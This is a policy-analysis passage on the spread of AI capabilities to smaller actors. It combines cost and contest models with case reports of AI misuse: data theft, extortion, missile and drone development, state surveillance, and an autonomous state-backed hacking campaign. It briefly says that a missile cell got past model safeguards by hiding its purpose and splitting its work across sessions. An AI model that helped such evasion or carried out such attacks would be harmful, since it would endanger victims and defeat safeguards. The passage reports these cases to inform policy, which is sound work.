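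Some invented numbers illustrate this. Suppose three actors in the world would pay $100 million for a dangerous capability, 30 would pay $10 million, 300 would pay $1 million, and so on. The capability costs $100 million today, and the cost falls threefold a year. The authorities accept 20 trusted users and have a budget of $100 million for watching the others, enough for 100 of them at $1 million each a year. Without any other control, the number of willing buyers reaches 120 after 3.4 years, and enforcement starts to fail. A control that makes the capability ten times as expensive postpones this to 5.5 years.

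Cheaper enforcement helps about as much. If monitoring each actor cost $100,000 instead of $1 million, the budget would last 5.3 years without the penalty and 7.4 years with it. Sytsma therefore recommends methods whose costs grow slowly as the number of actors rises. Automatic checks by a few large suppliers are more likely to meet that standard than checks that need an investigator for each customer.

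Raising the cost changes decisions only for actors close to the point where buying is worthwhile. In the example, a state that values the capability at $1 billion will still buy it at ten times the price, and a hobbyist who would pay $500 wasn't going to buy it anyway. The penalty stops only the actors in between, perhaps a mid-sized criminal group or a poor government, and only until costs fall further.

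Sytsma concludes that a regime fails only if three conditions hold at once, and that policy can influence two of them. One plausible reading is that the regime fails only if costs keep falling, there are more willing buyers than the authorities will tolerate, and enforcement costs grow faster than the enforcement budget. Governments have little power over the fall in costs, but they can reduce the number of willing buyers by raising the price, and can make enforcement cheaper.

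Sytsma advises using the time that restrictions provide to protect the other inputs needed to turn an AI capability into harm, since those may stay scarce after the models are widely available. This approach suits biological weapons better than hacking. A group with a model that explains how to grow a pathogen still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and suppliers can check who buys the materials and equipment. By contrast, a hacker needs little beyond a computer and a target with an unrepaired flaw.

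### Why leaders stay ahead

Falling costs help the leading developers too. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes an "access effect" from a "performance effect". The access effect is that more actors can afford to reach a given level of performance. For example, training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021. The performance effect is that every budget, including the largest, buys a better model than before.

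In their example, a large developer, a mid-sized company and an individual each have a fixed budget, and a certain capability appears once a model is good enough. At first, none of them can train such a model. The large developer can after one round of improvements, the company after a second, and the individual after a third. By then, the large developer is well past that level and may have found capabilities that nobody else has.

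The delay formula also gives the length of this lead if k is the ratio between the two budgets. If costs fall threefold a year, a company that spends a hundredth as much as the leader on training reaches the same capability 4.2 years later. The leaders keep raising their budgets, which widens the gap. Epoch AI estimates that frontier training costs grow 3.5-fold a year.

Defenders can get a head start if a dangerous capability appears first at a few large developers, because those developers can test for it and warn others. Pilz and colleagues suggest that the developers could also use their stronger models to find software flaws before weaker models can exploit them, as Anthropic's partners in Project Glasswing later did. Even a leading developer whose model is only slightly better can run many more copies of it than smaller actors can run of theirs.

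The head start doesn't help against every threat. Pilz and colleagues note that even an excellent protein model may not lead to a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker one. Performance on some tasks also has a ceiling. Programs have read handwritten digits with more than 99 percent accuracy since the early 2000s, so extra computing power gives a leader almost no advantage there. If a harmful task has such a ceiling, followers reach it too, and safety depends on whether attack or defence is easier at that level.

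### Do followers catch up in the end?

In theory, a leader's advantage can shrink even while its spending pulls away. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, measure models by their loss, the average penalty for failing to predict the next token. They use a standard formula in which loss falls ever more slowly as compute C grows:

loss = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

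One comparison involves a follower that always spends $1,000 on training and a leader that starts at $1,000 and multiplies its spending by about 3.6 each year. Both benefit equally from better hardware and software, which together multiply effective compute per dollar by 3.9 each year.

With these numbers, the gap in loss grows to about 0.20 after a little over three years, then shrinks to 0.09 after 10 years and 0.01 after 20. At a gap of 0.20, the leader's model typically assigns the correct next token 22 percent more probability than the follower's. At 0.01, the difference is about 1 percent. In the tenth year, the leader spends more than 300,000 times as much as the follower, but the gap is less than half its peak size.

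The formula describes how well models predict human text, and Gundlach and colleagues are unsure that it holds for models that learn by trial and error or from machine-written data, as the leading models now partly do. The evidence also doesn't clearly show convergence in training. On a test of academic knowledge, the gap to the best models narrowed quickly among models in a fixed price range but appeared constant or growing among models of a fixed size.

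Training compute explained an estimated 80 to 90 percent of performance at the frontier, according to *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026), which compared 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. The paper divided each model's score among training compute, progress shared by all developers, the developer's own methods, and other features of the model. The compute used to train the top model grew almost 5,000-fold over the period, while shared progress made compute only 7.5 times more effective.

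Efficiency mattered far more below the frontier. The compute needed to reach a modest score fell 50-fold among the major developers, and almost 8,000-fold when Mertens and colleagues included small ones. Private methods and shared progress contributed about equally to the major developers' gain. The most efficient large developer got about 60 times as much out of its compute as small developers did, though estimates for single companies are rough. Lacking that know-how affects a small actor much as a control that raises its costs would.

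The results support limiting compute to keep others from the frontier, but not to keep them below a fixed level of capability for long. They are also somewhat dated, because Mertens and colleagues left out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering and have accounted for much of the progress since. Epoch AI notes that capabilities recently improved for a year without much growth in training compute, so compute may now explain less of frontier developers' lead.

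Whether followers catch up also depends on the measure used. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to *Meek Models*, calls a measure "meek" if the gap between leader and follower eventually disappears, and "mighty" if it doesn't. Every measure with an upper limit is meek, because both models approach the limit. Under mild conditions, a measure without an upper limit is meek only if it grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, which itself grows extremely slowly.

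The same two models can look almost equal on one measure and far apart on another. Suppose the leader's model gets each step of a task right 99.9 percent of the time and the follower's 99 percent, and that any mistake ruins the task. On a 32-step task, the length of one of AISI's simulated network attacks, the leader's model would succeed 97 percent of the time and the follower's 72 percent. The longest task that each could finish half the time would be 693 steps for the leader's model and 69 for the follower's. The follower will catch up on any fixed task, because success can't exceed 100 percent, but the leader can stay ahead in the length of task its model can manage, which has no obvious ceiling.

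Fogelson and colleagues argue that a control on compute only delays harm that requires a fixed level of ability, such as reproducing a known software flaw or guiding a novice through the key steps of making a weapon. Once a model can do that, a better one adds little. A control can preserve a lasting gap between leaders and followers where harm depends on open-ended abilities, such as how many targets an attacker can hit at once or how well the attacker adapts to active defenders. Even where followers eventually catch up, the gap usually grows before it shrinks, so a control may look successful for years.

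## What have small and non-state actors done with AI so far?

The best-documented harmful use of AI so far is by criminals, who have used it mainly to steal data from more victims in less time. Few cases involving armed groups are known, and most of those concern weapons still in development. Lawful small actors have used similar models to prove a well-known conjecture and to reduce errors in Kenyan clinics. However, nobody records such successes as systematically as developers record misuse.

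### Where the evidence comes from

Most public evidence of misuse comes from the companies that supply the models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic chose the most notable cases, so they are a poor guide to typical misuse. A developer can also report only the misuse that it detects on its own servers, which excludes, for example, a gang running GLM-5.2 on a rented machine.

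Developers also have their own interests in publishing threat reports, which support the case for vetting users and can help a company in a dispute with competitors. In the same document, Anthropic accuses Alibaba of drawing more than 151 million exchanges from Claude between May and July 2026, about nine times the total it attributed to three other Chinese firms in February. Anthropic publishes some of the internet addresses involved, which other companies can compare with their own records, but outsiders cannot check much of the rest.

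Courts test evidence more thoroughly but slowly, and a prosecutor who can prove a theft may have little reason to establish which software the thief used. Claims about AI on the battlefield often come from those who gain by exaggerating, such as manufacturers looking for buyers and armed groups trying to frighten an enemy.

What we know also depends on what researchers choose to study. Khlaaf, West and Whittaker (2024) argued in *Mind the Gap* that the policy debate had focused on hypothetical biological, chemical and nuclear weapons and neglected surveillance and targeting, where armed forces were already using AI. Several of the 2026 cases support their argument. Bengio and colleagues note that many individual cases of AI-enabled scams and fraud have been recorded, but systematic data on how common or severe they are remains limited.

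### Criminals

In 2025, criminals used Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code in an extortion campaign against at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions, according to HSToday's *Report Details How Cybercriminals Are Exploiting AI for Extortion, Fraud, and Ransomware*. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) also described someone with only basic coding skills who had AI write ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays) and then sold it.

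The largest criminal cases of 2026 involve suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and threatening to publish it. They took more than a terabyte of data from one technology provider, including millions of payment card records. They also got into airline systems that held tens of millions of passenger records. One affiliate broke into a software company and reached the data of about 200 of its customers. Anthropic reports that one intrusion went from a single stolen credential to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours.

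ShinyHunters was stealing data on a large scale before it had AI agents, so these cases don't show how much the agents added. The case of a French-speaking activist who attacked European political parties, media and think tanks in the spring of 2026 is better evidence. Working alone, the activist got into at least 14 of 42 targets and copied about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions. The activist then built a dark-web search engine where users could search by name for people linked to a political movement. This work would ordinarily take a hacker and a small team of programmers.

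Talking to victims is most of the work in fraud, and AI can do much of it. A Chinese app studio ran more than 20 dating apps on which Claude posed as a person in about three-quarters of the profiles. In two weeks of April 2026, more than 4,700 fake personas exchanged messages with at least 25,000 people. Claude handled roughly 2.36 million messages, an average of up to about 94 per person. The studio still hired people for live video calls, which the model couldn't make.

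Some of these actors didn't pay for the AI they used. The activist worked for a month on stolen API keys, and a ShinyHunters affiliate used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack others. Another Russian-speaking criminal had demanded $1.5 million to $2.5 million for data stolen from an earlier victim. That criminal attacked about thirty AI companies in four days to try to reach an unreleased Claude model, but never reached it. None of the criminal operations in the report used Anthropic's Mythos-class models. This suggests that tighter controls kept criminals on weaker models, though those were good enough for the thefts described here.

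In the attacks Anthropic has reported, people still chose the victims and collected the money, and in several of the most serious cases a person directed every step. AI mainly replaced the human labour in between, so criminals could attack targets that previously weren't worth the effort. Most of the attacks relied on familiar weaknesses, such as stolen passwords and outdated software. These cases support a more limited claim than Anthropic's conclusion that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers.

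Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. They scored each account from 0 to 100 on the actor's intent and skill, how much the model could contribute, and the actual or potential harm. The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33 percent in the first half of that period to 56 percent in the second, though they acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. They included only accounts with enough detail to classify, which probably favours the more active ones.

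Most of these users wanted help preparing for attacks. About 69 percent had Claude help build attack tools, while only 6.5 percent used it to move between machines inside a victim's network. The second group had the highest average risk scores because they were using the model during an attack as well as asking it for code.

### How a state-backed group compares

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed a spying campaign against about thirty targets by a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state. The group got into government and critical infrastructure systems in several countries. Its operators chose the targets and controlled the final extraction of data, while Anthropic's model Claude did much of the work in between, choosing on its own what to examine next.

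Guru and colleagues gave this group the maximum score of 100, although it used only 30 distinct hacking techniques, fewer than several low-risk accounts. The group stood out because it had built software that let the model carry out one stage of an attack after another without waiting for instructions. But by September 2026, Anthropic was also finding criminals and lone individuals working this way, some of whom had downloaded free software that does much the same job.

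Anthropic probably goes too far in now saying that state-backed groups differ from criminal ones mainly in intent. A Russian espionage group in the same report pursued more than 20 chosen organisations, among them embassies, defence bodies and drone makers, and had AI agents rebuild its tools whenever security products recognised them. The criminals mostly took whatever they found unprotected. AI has reduced a state's advantage in labour, but a state can still spend months on one well-defended target that offers no profit.

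### Armed groups and lone attackers

The clearest case of an armed actor using a frontier developer's model comes from northern Yemen, most of which the Houthi movement controls. Anthropic does not say which organisation the users belonged to. They were working on a guided rocket, a ballistic missile with an intended range of more than 2,000 kilometres, and another family of missiles. They split engineering work among several copies of Claude, with one writing guidance software, another doing research and a third reviewing the first one's code.

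Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the cell's requests but not all, partly because the cell hid its purpose and split the work across many sessions. The cell test-fired a guided rocket, and within hours its members asked Claude why the test had gone wrong. Anthropic has no evidence that they ever fielded a working weapon. Armed groups still get their most capable missiles from state sponsors, but this cell, which already had the hardware and some expertise, made a serious attempt to develop some locally.

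In a second case, a team in Russia began work in May 2026 on a swarm of attack drones. Its members were apparently freelancers with no formal place in the state. They designed the drones to choose targets, including people, and to detonate without a human decision. They tested the software in simulation and loaded some of it onto real circuit boards. They claimed that the defence ministry funded them, but Anthropic could not verify this. Anthropic reported no evidence that the swarm ever flew.

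Claude wrote the software for those drones, but a much smaller model would have run on board. This limits what a supplier can achieve by closing an account. After Anthropic banned its accounts, the Yemeni cell still had the simulation tools it had built, which work offline.

The confirmed uses of AI to plan terrorist or similar attacks involve individuals. Police in Las Vegas said in January 2025 that the soldier who blew up a truck outside the Trump hotel had used ChatGPT to help plan the attack. According to US court filings, the man who bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs that May had researched explosives with an AI chat program. Both men could have found this kind of information elsewhere, so neither case shows that AI made the attack possible.

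Terrorist organisations have mostly used AI for propaganda. The Washington Post reported in May 2024 that supporters of Islamic State were circulating news bulletins with AI-generated presenters. Much of the other evidence is about what such groups would like to do. In December 2025, the Associated Press described a post on a pro-Islamic State website that urged supporters to make AI part of their operations. The post is evidence of interest, but it doesn't show that anyone acted on it.

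### Small states and hired contractors

A government that can't build a surveillance system itself can now have one built by very few people. One Claude subscriber, probably an independent consultant in Bamako, used the model to do most of the engineering for a platform that Mali's state intelligence service could use to monitor about 25 million SIM cards on all three national mobile networks. At the consultant's request, the component that writes a report on any phone number did not require a warrant. Anthropic banned the account, but this did not affect the finished platform, which runs on the intelligence service's own machines with a local model.

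Khlaaf and colleagues thought the debate was overlooking this kind of use. It doesn't require exceptional scientific ability, and controls on the newest models would hardly delay it.

Small companies also sell influence to political clients. LKM Company, a French advertising agency, used Claude to fill about 70 invented news sites with at least 8,913 articles in around 20 languages, varying its political stance by audience. Claude made the articles easy to produce, but hardly any real readers responded. Most of the other influence operations in Anthropic's report also got little response, and those that reached a large audience relied on state broadcasters.

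### Trials of help to novices

A criminal who succeeds with AI might have succeeded without it. To find out whether AI makes a difference, researchers have to give some people a model, give similar people only internet access, and compare the results.

Results in biology depend heavily on whether the task is done on paper or in a laboratory. Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic had participants write plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with the model scored about 2.5 times as high as those with only the internet. The groups were small, and someone with a good written plan would still have to do much more to obtain a weapon.

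*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), the largest laboratory trial, found much less benefit from AI. It randomly assigned 153 novices to work with AI models or with the internet alone on tasks that resemble steps in producing a virus. Only 5.2 percent of the AI group completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6 percent of the internet-only group, a difference that could easily be chance. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. The pooled results suggest that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but they are also consistent with anything from a modest reduction to a 2.6-fold increase.

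So few people finished in either group that the trial could not have detected a small effect on completion. The trial also tested models from mid-2025, which are now far behind the frontier. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a press release from the British government's Department for Science, Innovation & Technology, was more positive about the government's own research. It said AI was helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work previously beyond them. The two findings are compatible if AI helps with single steps but seldom gets a beginner through the whole sequence.

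The five biology cases in Anthropic's 2026 report involve working scientists rather than novices. Anthropic does not accuse them of intending harm, and most were doing research that could serve medicine or weapons. One planned experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Because of filters on Anthropic's stronger models, this researcher could use only two of its weakest, and the company judged their help to be mostly clerical. In other cases, filters designed to stop beginners had little effect. In one, Claude Opus 5 took about an hour to draft a complete grant application for research on viruses related to smallpox.

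Comparable trials on hacking are harder to find. AISI's tests mostly measure what a model does alone. Models completed under 9 percent of its apprentice-level cyber tasks in 2023 and about half in 2025. Guru and colleagues offer indirect evidence about human users. Among the banned accounts, a user's technical skill correlated only weakly (0.28) with the other parts of the risk score. Less skilled users may therefore be getting substantial help, but Claude graded their skill from their prompts, and there was no control group working without Claude.

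### The UK cyber test of December 2026

AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI expected no model released in 2026 to beat it. On December 1, AISI announced that GPT-6.2 Astra had taken control of the target systems in all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 attempts that ran to the end, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. In April, the best model AISI had tested, Claude Mythos Preview, finished an easier 32-step network in only three of 10 attempts.

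Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's successful runs cost a median of $168 and took a median of 15.4 hours, compared with $429 and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra. If a real network were so much harder that only one attempt in 20 succeeded, a success at the same price per attempt would still cost only about $3,400, a tiny fraction of the ransoms that criminals demand. The cost of computing is therefore unlikely to stop even a poor attacker.

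Other obstacles are more serious. AISI had switched off the safeguards that a paying customer would face, and those safeguards have become harder to beat. The time AISI's experts needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between two generations of models. No security staff or AI defenders watched for intruders during its tests of Zero Energy. The network had automatic protection, but one important Windows security feature was off for technical reasons.

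A setup error also made the test easier by giving the models access to internal systems that an outsider would first have to reach, though they still had no passwords. AISI described this starting point as one of "assumed compromise" (quoted in Mathur, *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*). The network was also small, with no real users and none of the cloud services that most organisations depend on. It is therefore unclear how well the results apply to real networks, which may be more closely monitored but often contain many old, neglected machines.

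Some of the limits could mean that AISI's results understate what the models can do. A person guiding the model, or a larger budget, might have achieved more, and AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. Tests on real products suggest that the ability extends beyond one simulation. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation, the model solved 63 percent of the easy challenges, 30 percent of the medium ones, 39 percent of the hard ones and none at the highest level.

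Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said the result doesn't prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. But he thought it possible, perhaps likely, that the newest models could compromise some British company networks unaided. A poorly resourced attacker would probably do best against organisations with the fewest defenders, such as small hospitals and town councils.

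Haigh also expects downloadable models with similar skills during 2027, which would let attackers avoid the host's filters. At the price AISI paid to run GLM-5.2, an attempt as long as GPT-6.2 Astra's median run would cost about $34. The date is less certain than the price because Haigh extrapolated it from the past lag between closed and downloadable models, and AISI has warned that this lag may not hold for the newest closed models.

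### What lawful small actors have achieved

In early November 2026, the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem about the limits of quantum computers. The proof shows that, on most random inputs, a quantum computer can't answer a yes-or-no question about a body of data with exponentially fewer looks at the data than an ordinary computer needs. The Quantum Insider reported in *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026) that the firm's research system found the proof on the third day of a run. A proof-checking program has verified it, and human experts have since worked through it.

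The system ran on an Anthropic model that the public can't use. A firm that could never have trained such a model got a first-rate result with it only because Anthropic gave the firm access. A university mathematician with the same idea but without that access would have had to use a weaker model.

Ordinary models have produced useful results in poorer countries. Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, worked with OpenAI on a tool that checks clinicians' decisions and warns them of likely mistakes. In a large study of 39,849 patient visits in working clinics, Korom and colleagues (2025) found that clinicians with the tool made 16 percent fewer errors in diagnosis and 13 percent fewer in treatment. They did not find a statistically significant improvement in patient outcomes. OpenAI also had an interest in a good result.

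Evidence on small firms is more mixed. In a randomised trial in 2023, Otis and colleagues gave Kenyan entrepreneurs a GPT-4-based business adviser and found no average effect on their business results. Entrepreneurs who had been doing well did about 15 percent better with the adviser, while those who had been struggling did about 8 percent worse. Current models are much stronger and might give better advice, but the trial is a reason not to assume that access alone helps a small business.

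Many scientists with legitimate uses for these models can't use them openly because they live in countries that American developers don't serve. Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

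## When does outside technology make its recipient stronger?

Whether a technology makes its recipient stronger depends partly on what it does for the recipient's opponents. A new AI model may let an extortion gang attack twice as many companies, but if it also lets those companies fix their security flaws twice as fast, the gang may be no better off.

### Strength is relative

Economists represent such rivalries with a contest success function, a formula that turns two sides' strengths into their chances of winning:

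A's chance of winning = a^m / (a^m + b^m)

Here a and b are the effective strengths of A and B, including skill, equipment and anything else they can use. The result can also represent each side's share of a divided prize, as Hirshleifer (1989) points out in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*. The exponent m sets how much an advantage in strength matters. *Contest Dynamics Between Cooperation and Exploitation* (2025) links values above 1 to conventional war and values below 1 to guerrilla war, where a weaker side has a better chance.

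Suppose two equally strong rivals can get a technology that doubles the strength of anyone who uses it fully. The numbers below are hypothetical.

| What happens | A's chance at m = 0.5 | At m = 1 | At m = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only A gets the technology and uses it fully | 0.59 | 2/3 | 4/5 |
| Only A gets it, but absorbs a quarter of the gain | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Both get it and use it fully | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
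| Both get it, but A absorbs a quarter and B everything | 0.44 | 0.38 | 0.28 |

When B gets the same technology and uses it equally well, A's chance returns to 1/2, but both have paid for the technology. Suppose the prize is worth $100 million, the technology costs $10 million, and m = 1. A expects $50 million if neither buys and about $57 million if only A buys. If both buy, each expects $40 million. Once A has bought, B will buy too, because it would otherwise expect only about $33 million. Rival Māori tribes faced much the same choice when traders sold them muskets.

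An actor that uses the technology poorly can even end up relatively weaker. In the last row, A becomes 25 percent stronger in absolute terms, but its chance at m = 1 falls from 0.50 to 0.38.

A side that is far behind also gains little from doubling its strength. A group with a hundredth of a government's strength would raise its chance of winning from 1 to 2 percent at m = 1, and from 9 to 12 percent at m = 0.5. But many non-state actors don't have to defeat a government. An extortion gang only has to beat one hospital with outdated software, and it may start out roughly equal to that hospital.

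Hirshleifer compared this formula with one in which the chance of winning depends on the difference between the two strengths instead of their ratio. The choice of formula matters when a technology reaches everyone. If strengths of 3 and 2 both double, the ratio stays the same, but the difference grows from 1 to 2, so under the second formula the stronger side gains even though both sides use the technology equally well. Economists haven't settled which formula fits real conflicts better.

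### What else a recipient needs

Outside technology strengthens its recipient most when rivals can't get it. Physical Superintelligence, the startup that proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, worked with a model that the public couldn't use. Few smaller actors get such access. When a hosted model is on general sale, their rivals can use it too, and the supplier can withdraw it.

Even an exclusive supply usually gives an advantage only until rivals catch up. The best open-weight models trail the frontier by about four months on general tests. If A has the technology to itself for four months and B then matches it, A's average chance over the year is 0.56 at m = 1. A would have the same average chance if it kept the technology to itself all year but absorbed only a quarter of the gain. A can also lose its whole lead by being slower to start using the model. If A gets a model four months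 before B but needs six months to put it to work, while B needs two, both are ready on the same day.

How much a recipient gains from outside technology depends on its absorptive capacity. *Who Can Change Course?* (2026) takes the idea from Cohen and Levinthal, who in 1990 defined it as a firm's ability to recognise, assimilate and apply outside knowledge. What a firm already knows limits what it can take in, so the ability builds up slowly. The 2026 review warns against applying the idea unchanged to countries, whose ministries, companies and citizens may want different things from a technology.

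In the trial with Kenyan entrepreneurs, the same AI adviser helped those who were already doing well and hurt those who were struggling. This supports the view that results depend partly on absorptive capacity. *The Deployment Wall* (2026) goes too far in arguing that differences in firms' results must come from absorptive capacity because frontier models are now broadly available. Some models are restricted, and firms also differ in money, data and customers.

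Skill helps little without the other things a task requires, such as money, people, territory and materials. Suppose a group spends 30 percent of an operation's time on planning and the rest on moving people and goods. If AI makes the planning ten times as fast, the whole operation takes 73 percent as long as before, so the group can carry out 1.37 times as many. Even if planning took no time, that figure would rise only to 1.43. *The Agentic Economy* (2026) lists the scarce inputs for smaller economies as computing power, reliable energy, good data, robots, trained specialists and institutions that can audit automated decisions.

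### Adopting a technology well

Many armed forces have acquired a new technology and used it badly. In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, Michael Horowitz (2018) applies his adoption-capacity theory to AI. According to this theory, how fast a military innovation spreads and whom it favours depend on how much money and organisational change it requires. The money required depends on the price of the hardware and on whether the technology also has a commercial market. The organisational change is hard if it alters what a force regards as its main job or threatens the status of an elite such as fighter pilots.

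The British navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918 but was so committed to battleships that it wanted planes mainly to spot targets for the battleships' guns. The American and Japanese navies had less invested in battleships and turned carriers into floating airfields. The Soviet Union later tried for decades to master carriers and failed. Mid-nineteenth-century European armies all had access to railways, rifles and the telegraph at about the same time, but Prussia was the first to combine them to move and concentrate forces quickly.

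By this reasoning, cheap innovations that upset established routines should favour small, new organisations, while expensive ones should favour rich states. Horowitz argued that if the useful military AI systems remain similar to commercial products, they will spread quickly and narrow the gaps between armed forces. But he also thought that if the decisive systems, such as software that coordinates a whole battle at machine speed, have no civilian equivalent, the first countries to build them may keep a long lead.

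Both patterns are visible now. The missile engineers in northern Yemen used the same commercial model as everyone else. Yet the Carnegie Endowment (2026) finds that even the US military faces barriers to adopting AI, especially in physical autonomous systems. *Constraint Breeds Lethality* (Ruzic, 2026) argues that the American problem is institutional, and that scarcity pushes adversaries towards choices that make their weapons deadlier than those built with abundant Western budgets. If that is right, the choices a small budget forces can partly offset its disadvantages.

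Ding and Dafoe (2023), in *Engines of power*, dispute the idea that commercial technology helps weaker armed forces catch up. They call AI a general-purpose technology, meaning one that keeps improving, spreads into nearly every activity and needs changes in other technologies before it delivers its full benefit. To electrify, an army needs more than a generator. It needs electricians, spare parts and suppliers for hundreds of different uses, and most of these come from the civilian economy. Armed forces with a strong civilian industry behind them should therefore gain the most, and if those forces are already the strongest, their lead grows.

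The paper's main evidence is the electrification of the British and Russian armed forces before and during the First World War. Russia had some excellent specialists. Its electric mines damaged two British ships in the Crimean War, and it pioneered the jamming of enemy radio in 1904. But it had no leading electrical companies, and it imported parts such as high-voltage transformers, which its own industry could not replace when the war cut off supplies. At Tannenberg in 1914, one of the two main Russian armies had 25 telephones. The Germans could follow Russian marching orders, and they captured about 100,000 men.

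Russia was generally poorer than Britain, which could explain the gap without any special role for electricity. To test this, Ding and Dafoe looked at submarines, which have few uses and need a narrower set of skills. Russia came much closer to keeping up in submarines. It launched the world's first submarine minelayer in 1912, and its *Bars*-class boats sank eight merchant ships in the Baltic in 1916–17, compared with a British total of 15 there. The comparison helps, but it covers only two countries, and Russian submarines also relied on German engines.

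Electricity took about four decades to transform industry, and in 2023 Ding and Dafoe suggested that AI's full military effects might not arrive until around the 2050s. AI has advanced so fast since then that their estimate now looks too late, although Carnegie's finding suggests that armed forces still adopt technology more slowly than laboratories improve it.

The contrast between electricity and submarines may tell us more about smaller actors than the date does. A state that wants AI throughout its army, hospitals and tax offices is in the position Russia was in with electricity. It lacks the necessary industry, and subscribing to an AI service won't supply it. A gang that wants to break into networks needs only one application, as Russia did with submarines, and a few capable people may be enough.

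### Do AI agents bring their own skill?

These arguments all assume that the recipient has to supply the skill. An army has to learn to use a generator, but an AI agent can plan a job, write the software, detect its own mistakes and try again. If the skill comes with the technology, a recipient's absorptive capacity should matter much less. War on the Rocks published a version of this argument, in which AI, together with better robots and sensors, lets ever-smaller groups use targeted violence from a distance.

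The objection is strongest for work done entirely on computers. GPT-6.2 Astra took over AISI's hardened test network without human help, and the French-speaking activist did a small team's work alone. In such cases, a recipient with modest skills might get most of the gain, whereas an earlier recipient would have gotten a quarter.

It is much weaker for physical work. In the laboratory trial, novices with AI were no more likely to complete the core steps than those with only the internet, and Anthropic has no evidence that the engineers in Yemen ever fielded a working weapon. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) judge in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* that capable agents will probably make terrorist attacks more frequent and more successful by lowering barriers of knowledge and execution. They are less sure that attacks will become more severe, because physical barriers remain. Their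 probabilities concern only the direction of change and assume that terrorist groups get access to capable systems.

Kempkey and colleagues also describe knowledge that people still learn mainly from other people, such as how to get a drone past an enemy's countermeasures. Drone attacks by Mexican cartels rose from five in 2020 to 233 in 2022, and to 260 in the first half of 2023 alone. Cartel members have reportedly joined Ukraine's foreign legion to train as drone pilots, although the rise in attacks began before those reports. Kempkey and colleagues conclude that human skill has spread from war zones so far, but AI knowledge has not.

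The recipient also has to judge the agents' work. This is easier for a hacker, who knows at once whether an agent has got into a system, than for a ministry, which may not find out for a year that an agent's redesign of its benefits system was bad. *The Agentic Economy* argues that a company can use AI widely and still be unable to check its outputs, manage its errors or decide when a person should step in.

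If agents do remove the need for skill, however, they would remove it for the recipient's rivals as well. At m = 1, an unskilled side that had been absorbing a quarter of the gain, while its skilled rival absorbed all of it, would see its chance rise from 0.38 to 1/2, drawing level but not pulling ahead. The outcome would then depend more on money, materials and territory, which agents don't provide.

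Catching up is still a large change when the weaker side is a criminal. The two sides may also not absorb agents equally well, even if both can buy them. A gang can start using a new agent the same day, while a hospital has to test each fix and schedule time to take its systems offline. If the gang gets the full gain and the hospital gets a quarter of it, the gang's chance at m = 1 is 0.62. Agents therefore make absorptive capacity less of a barrier to hacking, but a shortage of it can still hold back defenders.

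### When a leader blocks a transfer

A supplier that might later become the recipient's enemy has to consider how the technology will affect its own position. *Geopolitical Frictions and Technology Transfers* (Camacho, Garfinkel and colleagues, 2025) models this decision with two countries that have equal resources. The leader has better technology, so it gets more out of its resources than the laggard does. The technology is dual-use, meaning it helps a country produce both consumer goods and arms.

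First, the leader decides whether to offer its technology and the laggard decides whether to accept it. Then each country divides its capacity between goods and arms. If peace holds, each consumes its own goods and the arms are worthless. If conflict breaks out, both countries' goods go into a common pool, and each country takes a share in proportion to its arms, which is the contest formula with m = 1.

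A technology transfer lets the laggard produce more goods, which enlarges the pool that the leader may partly win. But the laggard also buys more arms, which reduces the leader's share and makes the leader spend more on arms too. When conflict is certain, a laggard less than one-third as productive as the leader puts everything into arms, including the gains from any small improvement in its technology, so the leader loses. Above one-third, small improvements benefit both countries.

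A complete transfer raises the laggard's productivity much more, and it can carry a poor laggard past the range in which the leader loses. If conflict is certain, solving the model's equations gives a cut-off of one-eighth: the leader gains from a complete transfer only if the laggard starts with more than one-eighth of its productivity. For example, if a leader that could produce 1 unit of goods without arming faces a laggard 5 percent as productive, it ends up with 0.64 units if it blocks the transfer and 0.50 if it allows it, so it blocks. The transfer would have raised the laggard's amount from 0.18 to 0.50 and the two countries' total from 0.82 to 1. If the laggard is 20 percent as productive, the leader agrees to the transfer because its own amount rises from 0.42 to 0.50.

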